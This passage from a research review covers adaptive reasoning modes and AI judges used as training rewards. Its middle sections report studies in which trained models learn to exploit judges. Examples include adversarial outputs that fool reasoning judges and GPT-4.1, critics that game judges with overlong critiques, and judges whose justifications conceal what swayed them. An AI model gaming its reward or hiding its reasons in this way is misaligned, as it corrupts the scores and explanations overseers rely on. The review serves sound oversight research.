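
Rewarding certainty from the start caused a complete collapse, and accuracy on OCR-Reasoning, the harder benchmark, fell below its starting level. Rewarding uncertainty throughout kept both modes in use but did not teach the model when to use them, since it thought more often on the easier benchmark than on the harder one.

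Wang and colleagues also tested the finished model on all eight of their benchmarks with thinking forced on or off. It averaged 74.9 when it never thought, 75.2 when it always thought and 76.1 when it chose. Using the better forced mode for each benchmark would give 75.7, so the model seems to make some useful choices within benchmarks. The gain is small, though, and most of these benchmarks leave little room for thinking to help.

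Wang and colleagues' rule favours the mode the model already uses more often, which could entrench that choice. Suppose the model thinks in 15 of 16 samples and is right in 13 of those 15, and its one direct answer is also right. Direct answering then has the higher accuracy, 100% against 87%, but the rule still favours thinking because the 100% is based on a single answer. This avoids overreacting to luck, but it also makes the model less likely to try direct answers on questions that may not need thinking.

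*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gets around the shortage of samples by running both modes several times on every training item. The model earns a bonus for thinking where thinking is clearly more accurate, and for answering directly where that is reliable and clearly better. A second control counteracts either mode if it takes over the whole batch. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.6 overall while thinking on 52% of items, compared with 70.7 for a model trained to think every time and 65.0 for one that never did. But on mathematics, where thinking matters most, it scored 67.2 against 71.9 for the model that always thinks, a substantial selection regret that the overall average hides.

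Other experiments show how easily training can produce a model that never reasons or one that always does. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found that a length penalty on wrong answers, with a weight of only 0.01, was enough to make a model stop reasoning. In *Ada-RS* (2026), a model still reasoned every time after simple training on preferred and rejected responses.

### Choosing without special training

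Some models choose reasonably well when to reason if the prompt tells them how to decide. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of switching between quick answers and reasoning in six models, on problems in mathematics, science and code. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model to answer simple problems directly and reason thoroughly about complex ones. Another has the model rate the problem's difficulty first, then uses that rating to set the mode. A third starts in the quick mode and switches to reasoning if the model's word choices become uncertain. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

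| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 85.0 | 70.0 | 54.5 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 50.9 | 16,400 |
| Never think | 86.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 52.4 | 5,500 |
| Model chooses, by prompt | 85.4 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 57.6 | 12,400 |
| Difficulty rating first | 85.8 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 14,300 |
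| Switch when uncertain | 84.8 | 63.3 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 55.8 | 21,200 |

The averages here are calculated from the five benchmark scores. Ning and colleagues report averages 10 points lower for every method, apparently by mistake, but the differences between methods are the same.

Choosing by prompt beat both fixed modes. It also beat using the better fixed mode for each benchmark, which would average 56.0, but that lead depends on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME, choosing by prompt averages 52.0 and using the better fixed mode for each benchmark averages 52.5. On code, the model would have scored higher if it had never used thinking.

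The ranking also changes from model to model. Choosing by prompt beat both fixed modes in three of the six models, including the two largest. The smallest model did best by never thinking, and in the other two, always thinking was more accurate than choosing by prompt. Still, the HRBench prompt worked much better than the one in the RACER experiments, where judges requested reasoning at least 99.5% of the time. This may be partly because the HRBench prompt describes when not to think.

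In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between methods of reasoning rather than amounts of it. They prompted models to solve logic puzzles in four ways, such as making an assumption and looking for contradictions, or building a chain of deductions. On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the model Phi-4 scored between 45.1% and 49.0% with each method, and 47.2% when it was free to choose. At least one method succeeded on 82.9% of the puzzles. They conclude that always choosing the best method could raise scores by up to 40 points.

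This is a hindsight score, and luck could account for all of it. If every puzzle were equally hard and each attempt had a 47% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 92% of the time, even if all four used the same method. The observed 82.9% is lower, presumably because some puzzles are harder. Running one method four times would show how much of the gap comes from using different methods. On a second set of puzzles, the gap was only 4 to 10 points.

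Phi-4 also mostly used the same method when it was free to choose. It made assumptions and tested them in 88% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues checked.

Models sometimes change method as a problem grows. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a set of on-off variables and the results of several trials. The models had to find the two variables that determined the result under a given logical rule. They could test one pair at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit. With three variables, they mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables rose to 16 (120 possible pairs), they shifted towards elimination, although nothing in the experiment rewarded them for saving effort.

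The exceptions were the rule that gives a positive result when exactly one of the two variables is on, and the opposite rule. Elimination works less well for these. If eight of 16 variables are on in a trial with a positive result, 28 pairs remain possible when both variables must be on, but 64 remain when exactly one must be on. DeepSeek's models shifted less under these two rules, and Qwen's hardly shifted at all.

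This resembles the shift Payne and colleagues saw in students, who changed how they searched when the probabilities became unequal. Hu and colleagues interpret the models' shift as a sensible use of limited resources. But they didn't force the models to use each method, so it isn't clear that the shift improved accuracy or saved work. The models may also be following a pattern from their training data, if people tend to write out eliminations for larger puzzles. An AI judge identified the methods from the text, and it agreed with human labels on 86% of a test sample.

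### Collapse and human routines

Like the people in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment who kept a routine after the payoffs changed, a collapsed model keeps using one strategy when another would sometimes do better. But most of those people had first found a strategy that worked, and it became a mistake only when the payoffs changed. A model can collapse while its rewards stay the same, because it stops trying a mode before learning where that mode is useful.

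The remedies for collapse therefore don't solve the problem of routines. Length caps, balance terms and entropy rewards act only during training. Afterwards, a model that still uses all its modes chooses among them by whatever rule it learned, and that rule may not suit new items. Kassenaar and colleagues' model hadn't collapsed and could still use Long, but it gave brief answers to school problems in GSM8K that needed more thought.

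## What happens when a model is trained to please a reasoning judge

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers. When developers use the judge to train another model, the answers change, because the model writes more of whatever the judge scores highly. Some of these answers will be better, and others will be bad ones that the judge overrates. A judge that errs on only 5% of a benchmark could err on most of the answers it scores by the end of training, even if the judge never changes. Rising scores without better answers are usually called reward hacking.

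In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems with an AI judge's scores as the only reward. In one case, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of a model's answers to new problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of judge and model. The larger model could have improved more, since it gained about five points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead.

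Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training generally ended up accepting fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). But the more accurate judge isn't always safer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two related judges. The trained model learned to exploit the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run.

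### Reasoning judges in training

If reasoning makes judges more accurate on many benchmarks, it might also make them harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as a reference judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

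The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how close their score was to the reference judge's. A score off by 3 earns 1 − 3²/9² = 0.89 instead of 1.

Liu and colleagues used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the trained models scored close to the maximum with their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge varied much more. The agreement figures below come from a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

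| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| The same, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Low by the end |

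A judge's agreement on fixed answers poorly predicted the results of training with that judge. The reference judge gave low scores to models trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table, and high scores to models trained with the judge that had the lowest.

Using a larger non-reasoning judge delayed the fall in the reference judge's scores, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented it. Liu and colleagues also varied how much the 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned, making versions that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Models trained with the 43-token version showed the most reward hacking. The reference judge's scores also fell over the course of training with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

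### What the high scores meant

The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also did very well on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 89.6%, against 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. On the hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, against o3's 86.8%. But another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, came close to o3 on both parts, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

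Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that both models had learned to produce adversarial outputs rather than to write well. Such outputs mislead AI judges into giving high scores instead of doing what the user asked. The first model consistently used the same approach in the 100 examples they inspected. The reference judge's instructions already warned against adversarial outputs, and rewriting them to target this approach didn't help. The approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training.

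The trained model had found a weakness that its own judge shared with the reference judge and GPT-4.1, so the reference judge's high scores don't show that reasoning judges resist reward hacking. The reasoning judges may have copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why models trained with judges that skipped the imitation stage fooled only those judges.

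The reasoning judges' failure was worse in one respect, because it was harder to detect. A gap between the non-reasoning judge's scores and the reference judge's revealed the problem, but there was no such gap with a reasoning judge, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

The study doesn't settle whether reasoning judges can improve a model before the hacking starts. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably once the models found the adversarial approach. The slow rise may have been real improvement, but the scores can't establish that because the models later fooled the same judge.

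### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind that adds a critic to help the judge. A model solves a competition mathematics problem, then the same model, in a second role, writes a critique of the solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic benefits from exposing errors the judge would otherwise miss.

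The trained model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

They measured the judge's decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information:

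MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its coefficient is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 72%, but its coefficient falls to 0.20. The coefficient is the better measure, because a judge that accepted everything would still be 70% accurate.

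Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily during training. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed high after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

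The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower training, though, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

Debate gives the model a second way to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these also leave less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

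A simpler remedy was to have the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, but the model then learned to exploit the judge faster. This is a concern for judges such as RM-R1 and Mix-GRM, which also compare answers in pairs.

### The same answers under different strategies

How easily a model can exploit a judge depends on the judge's evaluation strategy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The answer format discouraged reasoning, so only about 20% of the answers were right. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not improve.

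Zhou then had the original model judge the trained model's wrong answers in different ways. When it only scored each answer, it accepted 89% of them. When it was told to recompute the solution independently, it still accepted 72%. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the trained model's answer the whole time. Telling a judge to check the work is evidently much less effective than making it commit to its own answer first.

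A judge that first solved the problem without seeing the model's answer also worked as a source of training reward. In three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method requires that the judge can solve the problem and can compare the model's answer with its own. On coding problems, committing to a solution first made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

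For open-ended answers, the choice of criteria can reverse which answer a judge prefers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with gpt-oss-120b scoring its answers against rubrics. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubrics, they also rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so training had mostly taught the model to include more.

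### Can an answer influence the judge's choice of mode?

These results are relevant to the risk, mentioned earlier for RM-R1 and BR-RM, that a trained model could steer the judge's choice of strategy. If features of an answer influence which mode the judge chooses, training can favour answers that trigger the weaker mode. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on a self-selecting judge.

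By Zhou's figures, a judge accepts 89% of wrong answers when it scores them directly and 1.2% when it commits to its own answer first. Suppose a judge can use either method and scores directly 10% of the time. It will accept about 10% of wrong answers (0.1 × 89% + 0.9 × 1.2%). If some turn of phrase raises the chance of direct scoring to 50%, the judge will accept about 45% of the wrong answers that contain it.

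The phrase barely helps right answers, because the judge accepts roughly 97% of them in either mode. Training would therefore reinforce it mainly on problems the model can't solve. This fits Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where models learned to exploit judges only when trained on hard problems. The rewards alone would make the phrase more common, even if the model had no information about the judge's modes.

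The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic. As training went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge hadn't changed, so the model's new answers must have caused this. In a separate test, the model learned to exploit the judge faster when the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its evaluations to fewer than 50 words. Training may therefore be able to push a judge towards a kind of evaluation that is easier to exploit. But this judge had no separate modes to choose from, and nobody has shown that the shorter evaluations caused its errors.

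Some ways of choosing a mode look easier for the trained model to exploit than others. E-GRM skips long reasoning when its quick verdicts agree, so an answer that consistently gets a favorable quick verdict also avoids the closer check. RM-R1's label is supposed to describe the question, which the trained model can't change, but the wording of the answers could still affect the label on borderline questions, such as the one about paracetamol. The router that sends unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge is somewhat harder to exploit, because answers get more scrutiny as they move away from the router's training data.

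A judge can also choose its criteria before it sees any answers. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training worked better with a judge that wrote its criteria from the question alone than with one that wrote new criteria for each answer. This may be because answers can influence the criteria in their own favour, or because criteria that vary between answers make the scores noisier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the choice partly random by dropping some of a rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring every answer to a prompt on the rest.

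A judge that chooses its strategy without seeing the answers can miss the best reason to change it, because that reason may be in an answer. A casual question about holiday plans wouldn't normally require calculation, but checking an answer that converts a budget between three currencies would. A judge that chose its strategy from the question alone might never check the sums.

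## What overseeing the choice of strategy would require

To tell whether a judge chose a good strategy, an overseer (a person or system that checks the judge) has to know which mode the judge declared, which procedure it followed, and what verdicts its other modes would have given. A log of verdicts contains none of this. RM-R1 writes down its declared mode, and the text that follows is some evidence of the procedure. But someone has to run the other modes to get their verdicts.

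Verdicts alone don't show whether a judge chose the wrong mode or carried out the right one badly. In the invented example from earlier, quick judging is right on 60% of mathematics items and solving first is right on 85%. Suppose judge A carries out both modes that well but solves first on only half of the items, so its accuracy is 72.5%. Judge B always solves first but makes more mistakes in its solutions, and its accuracy is also 72.5%. If both judges had to solve every item first, A's accuracy would rise to 85% and B's wouldn't change. Choosing modes better would therefore help A but not B, which needs to get better at mathematics.

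A judge might also label every item "Reasoning" and then discuss the tone of the answers without solving anything. Its results could look just like B's, even if it had been told to solve each item first. To catch this, an overseer would have to check whether the judge follows the procedure it declares, and the judge's written reasoning does not always reliably show that.

### A forced-mode test

For a forced-mode test, the overseer draws items at random from the judge's real work and gets trusted labels for them. These are correct verdicts from a source independent of the judge, such as experts with enough time or a program that runs the code in both answers. The judge evaluates each item several times with a free choice of mode and several times forced into each mode. For each kind of item, the gap in accuracy between the best single mode and the free choice estimates selection regret.

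The overseer should settle the categories before seeing any results. It also helps to pick the best mode using half of the items and measure the gap on the other half, because otherwise the mode that scored well by chance will look best. The overseer should draw the items at random, because testing only those on which the judge seems unsure will leave out its confident mistakes.

Suppose a judge makes 10,000 judgments a day, and 1% of them are about medication. A random 2% sample of a day's judgments would contain 200, of which about two would be about medication. On roughly 13% of days, it would contain none. The overseer therefore needs to sample medication judgments separately, and a sample of 200 would include every one made over two days.

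Suppose the judge evaluates 80% of these questions quickly, and that quick judging is right 70% of the time while solving first is right 90% of the time. The judge then gets about 148 of the 200 right (74%) when it chooses freely and about 180 when it has to solve first. The estimated regret is 16 points, give or take about seven. This lowers the judge's overall accuracy by only 0.16 points, which nobody would notice, but it amounts to 16 avoidable wrong verdicts every day.

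Smaller gaps take much more work to find. If exactly one of the two modes is right on a fifth of the items, detecting a five-point gap reliably takes about 600 items. That is six days' worth of medication questions, and an expert spending ten minutes on each would need 100 hours.

A forced-mode test measures how well the judge performs in each mode now. A judge that has nearly stopped using a mode may do badly when forced to use it, only because training has stopped improving its performance in that mode. The test would then favour the mode the judge already prefers, although a bit more training might reverse the result.

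### Escalation thresholds

Labelled items can also be used to set a rule in advance for when to trust a judge. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a cheap judge evaluates each item first, and the system passes the item to a stronger judge if the first one's confidence is below a threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict.

They measure confidence by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. They start with a very strict confidence threshold and loosen it step by step as long as the labelled items support it. Suppose 200 labelled items pass a threshold and the judge is wrong on 12 (6%). The true error rate could be higher, but with 90% confidence it is below about 9%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit. With 16 errors (8%), the upper bound is about 11%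 and the threshold fails.

Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using 500 human-labelled items for calibration and a target of 90% agreement with people. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave verdicts on 55.7% of items. More than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges. Treating GPT-4's own probabilities as accurate met the target in only 42% of splits. Using GPT-4 with a threshold that kept errors on the labelled items below 10%, without allowing for chance, met it in 47.5%.

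*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a successor to this method, shows the judge the two answers in both orders and averages its preferences, so that a habit of picking the first answer counts as uncertainty. It also sets the threshold by a less strict rule. For a 10% error limit, each wrong verdict the system accepts adds 0.9 to a total, each correct one subtracts 0.1, and the total must be −1 or lower. Nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts just pass (9 × 0.9 − 91 × 0.1 = −1), and ten fail. Average error rates stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of items that received a verdict ranged from 25% for a small judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, to 98% for a larger one on RewardBench.

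Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stricter than the one in *SCOPE*. It holds for at least 90% of the calibration samples someone might draw, whereas *SCOPE* keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over such samples. An overseer who will calibrate once and then rely on the result for months should prefer the stricter guarantee.

The same researchers later applied the idea to a judge with two modes in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, first from its own knowledge and then, if it is unsure, with a web search. The researchers ran both modes on every labelled item to set a threshold for each mode. This makes the paper the closest published work to a forced-mode test with calibrated escalation. The table shows the share of answers that received a verdict with an error limit of 20%,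 first without search and then with it.

| Judge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% / 91% | 1% / 14% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% / 100% | 7% / 82% | 3% / 100% | 5% / 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% / 100% | 14% / 81% | 15% / 100% | 35% / 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% / 100% | 22% / 83% | 21% / 100% | 40% / 85% |

Search clearly helps, but this comparison lacks a judge that searches every time, so it doesn't isolate the value of choosing when to search. Search also made the judge less certain on 14–29% of items. The separate threshold for the search mode is useful because it stops the system from accepting a verdict only on the grounds that the judge looked something up.

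Calibration handles confident mistakes better than E-GRM's fixed rule of four matching verdicts out of five. If a judge is often confident and wrong, the labels show this, and the system accepts fewer of its verdicts. Roughly for this reason, only 14% of the HotpotQA verdicts from the smallest judge in the table were accepted. But calibration limits the error rate across the whole mix of items, not for each kind. A system could be wrong on half of its medication questions and 9.5% of everything else, and still meet a 10% limit overall.

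The guarantee for two modes also has a gap. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results use the best pair from a search over many, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair looks good by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. Even a perfect guarantee would limit only the errors, and the overseer still wouldn't know whether another mode would have done better.

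### Fixing the mode for high-stakes items

Developers can take the choice away from the judge where mistakes matter most. In the medication example, requiring the judge to always solve first would recover all 16 points. If solving first takes six times as much computation as a quick verdict, this rule adds at most 4% to the day's total computation, because only 80 items switch from a quick verdict to solving first.

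The rule has to recognise the items it covers, though. If it catches 90% of medication questions, the judge still chooses the mode for the rest, and those are probably the ones that don't look medical, such as a request for spinach recipes from someone who takes blood thinners. The rule also has to set the right mode. Making the judge solve the question first would be a poor rule for safety questions where the best answer is a refusal.

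A rule can fix the order of the judge's steps as well as the mode. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries by writing notes on each one, with quotations from the source text, before stating any preference. The judges couldn't edit the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them. Irrelevant labels on the summaries then affected the verdicts and explanations less than they did with ordinary prompts. This is evidence that the procedure makes judgments more stable, but not that it makes them more accurate, and a biased judge could still write biased notes. The result does fit Zhou's finding that making a judge write down its own answer first worked far better than telling it to check the work.

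### Testing again when the items change

The guarantees behind calibrated thresholds assume that new items come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Training another model on the judge's scores breaks this assumption because the model's answers keep changing. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which such guarantees fail after the mix changes unless someone verifies them again.

Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* after about three months. Most of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds still worked. With a 20% limit, the error rate was 15% on TriviaQA and 18% on HotpotQA, almost the same as before. This suggests that the thresholds can tolerate changes in the web pages, but it is little evidence that they would work on a new mix of items, because the questions and answers were the same.

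*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring the thresholds over a moving window and recalibrating when they drift too far. Recalculating the thresholds takes little compute, but it requires new labels, which are expensive to collect.

An overseer can count the declared modes on all 10,000 judgments without any labels, and a change of two percentage points from one day to the next would be hard to attribute to chance. But these counts can miss a change like the one that caught out participants in the stock market game, where only the best strategy changed and everything else looked the same. Detecting such a change requires labelled samples at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed. If the judge's accuracy on some category falls from 90% to 80%, about 200 labelled items from before the change and 200 from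 after are usually enough to detect the drop.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Another approach is to train the judge differently. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation.

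On HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with human reviews, RM-R1 gave reasons that didn't match the reference for 32.9% of its correct verdicts. Guo and colleagues' reasoning judge was about equally accurate, but its reasons didn't match for 59.0% of its correct verdicts. Reasoning at length usually reduced the share of mismatches. The share fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

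Rewarding judges only for correct verdicts tended to make the problem worse. The share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose in five of the six combinations of judge size and benchmark. For a Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters, tested on HelpSteer3, it rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the share fell to 29.2% and accuracy reached 76.3%.

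The better reasons also seemed to make the judges more useful for training. Lai and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on each judge's scores. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with the original Qwen3 judge, to 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone, and to 61.7 with the one trained on reasons too. They also report that a judge's match on reasons predicted these results much better than its accuracy did (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.37 on HelpSteer3), but these correlations come from a small number of closely related judges.

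*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge partial credit for its reasons. One component lists the points that a good evaluation should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the score is 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*). A judge that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earns this credit only if its verdict is correct, because otherwise training could reward an evaluation that sounds good but reaches the wrong verdict. The trained judge gave unreliable evaluations for 17.1% of its correct verdicts, compared with 25.8% without this part of the reward.

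Neither method rewards the choice of mode itself. A developer could run every mode on each training item and reward the judge for picking the one that did best, but chance can decide which mode that is. If quick judging is right 80% of the time on an item and solving first is right 74% of the time, the worse mode will tie or win about half the time after eight runs of each. BR-RM's separate reward for its choice of dimensions failed partly because of this sort of noise. Rewarding the mode that does better across a whole category would be less noisy, but it would teach the judge nothing about exceptions within the category. The balance term that kept Kassenaar and colleagues' modes in use doesn't solve the problem, since it rewards variety rather than good choices.

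### Does the written reasoning show what drove the verdict?

A judge can give good reasons that had nothing to do with its verdict. R-Align's comparison can't detect this, because it checks whether the reasons are sound, not whether the judge used them. Rewarding sound reasons might even teach a judge to write whatever reasons the checker scores highly.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether judges mention what influences them. They gave six judges pairs of answers with made-up labels, for example that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. With explanations of factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its justifications never mentioned the dates. With creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 percentage points,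 and its justifications never mentioned the dates either.

Some judges mentioned the date labels more often, but not reliably. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its justifications on factual questions but only 5% on creative writing, although the labels affected its verdicts about equally in both. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment of the same kind, found no mentions.

These models were older and wrote short justifications instead of reasoning at length, so current reasoning judges may disclose more. Still, the results suggest that a judge's explanation isn't enough to infer its strategy. A justification that discusses accuracy and clarity doesn't prove that the judge compared the answers on those criteria.

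An overseer can get better evidence by changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes. Marioriyad and colleagues did this with labels, and an overseer could do the same with the judge's own work. In the earlier heat pump example, if the judge calculates that a unit of heat costs 9p, the overseer could change this to 81p in the judge's text and let it continue. If the judge still prefers the report with the right figure, it may not have been relying on its calculation. It may also have noticed the false figure and corrected it, so a single item proves little. But a judge that ignores its own solutions on hundreds of items probably isn't solving first in any useful sense.

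### Can models predict their own accuracy?

If a judge could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, it could request a slower mode or a stronger judge for them. Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't work well. In *SCOPE*, four judges' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they hadn't trained on. Some of that gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the trained predictions came from an added component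 that reads the model's internal state, not from what the model wrote.

But the models' predictions followed their accuracy close to the training data and their consistency further away. Consistency here means how strongly a model favoured one answer, right or wrong. On new medical topics, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was often very confident about questions on which it reliably picked the same wrong option. On new kinds of arithmetic, which were much closer to the training questions, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99.

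So a judge trained to predict its own errors would probably do worst on unfamiliar items where it is consistently wrong, as with the agreement test in E-GRM. The models in this experiment answered questions without reasoning and did not judge anything, so the numbers may not carry over. To choose a mode, a judge also has to predict the difference in its accuracy between the modes rather than just its own errors, and it can learn to do that only from runs in both modes. A judge that expects to be right 60% of the time in either mode gains nothing by switching, while one that expects 80% in its current mode and 95% in the other should switch despite its high confidence.

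### Holding people to account for how they decide

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, distinguishes between holding people responsible for how they work and holding them responsible for their results. Verdict-only reward resembles outcome accountability, and R-Align adds something like process accountability.

De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged many researchers' conclusion that process accountability is better than outcome accountability. In their three studies, people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments when each cue simply added to the answer, as an extra bedroom adds to the price of a house. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. They explain that having to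 justify the process helps people work out explicit rules, but doesn't improve judgments that rest on memories of similar cases. The effect also varied with people's analytical ability and thinking style.

Even the benefit in simple tasks may not be dependable. A 2017 article by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen is titled *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. The finding about strategy use is the more discouraging one for an overseer, because people who had to explain how they judged kept using the same strategies.

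Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports long-term benefits from it in a ten-month forecasting tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Those benefits make sense if forecasters need time to learn from results. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) adds that accountability generally didn't help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made people less accurate.

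Telling people whether they were right differs from holding them accountable for their decisions. Such feedback seems to help people find a good strategy more than it helps them give up an old one. In Lieder and Griffiths' loan experiment, participants who were told whether they were right improved by about ten points over 100 decisions. Bröder and Schiffer's participants also got feedback, in the form of their earnings each round, but many kept a strategy that had stopped paying.

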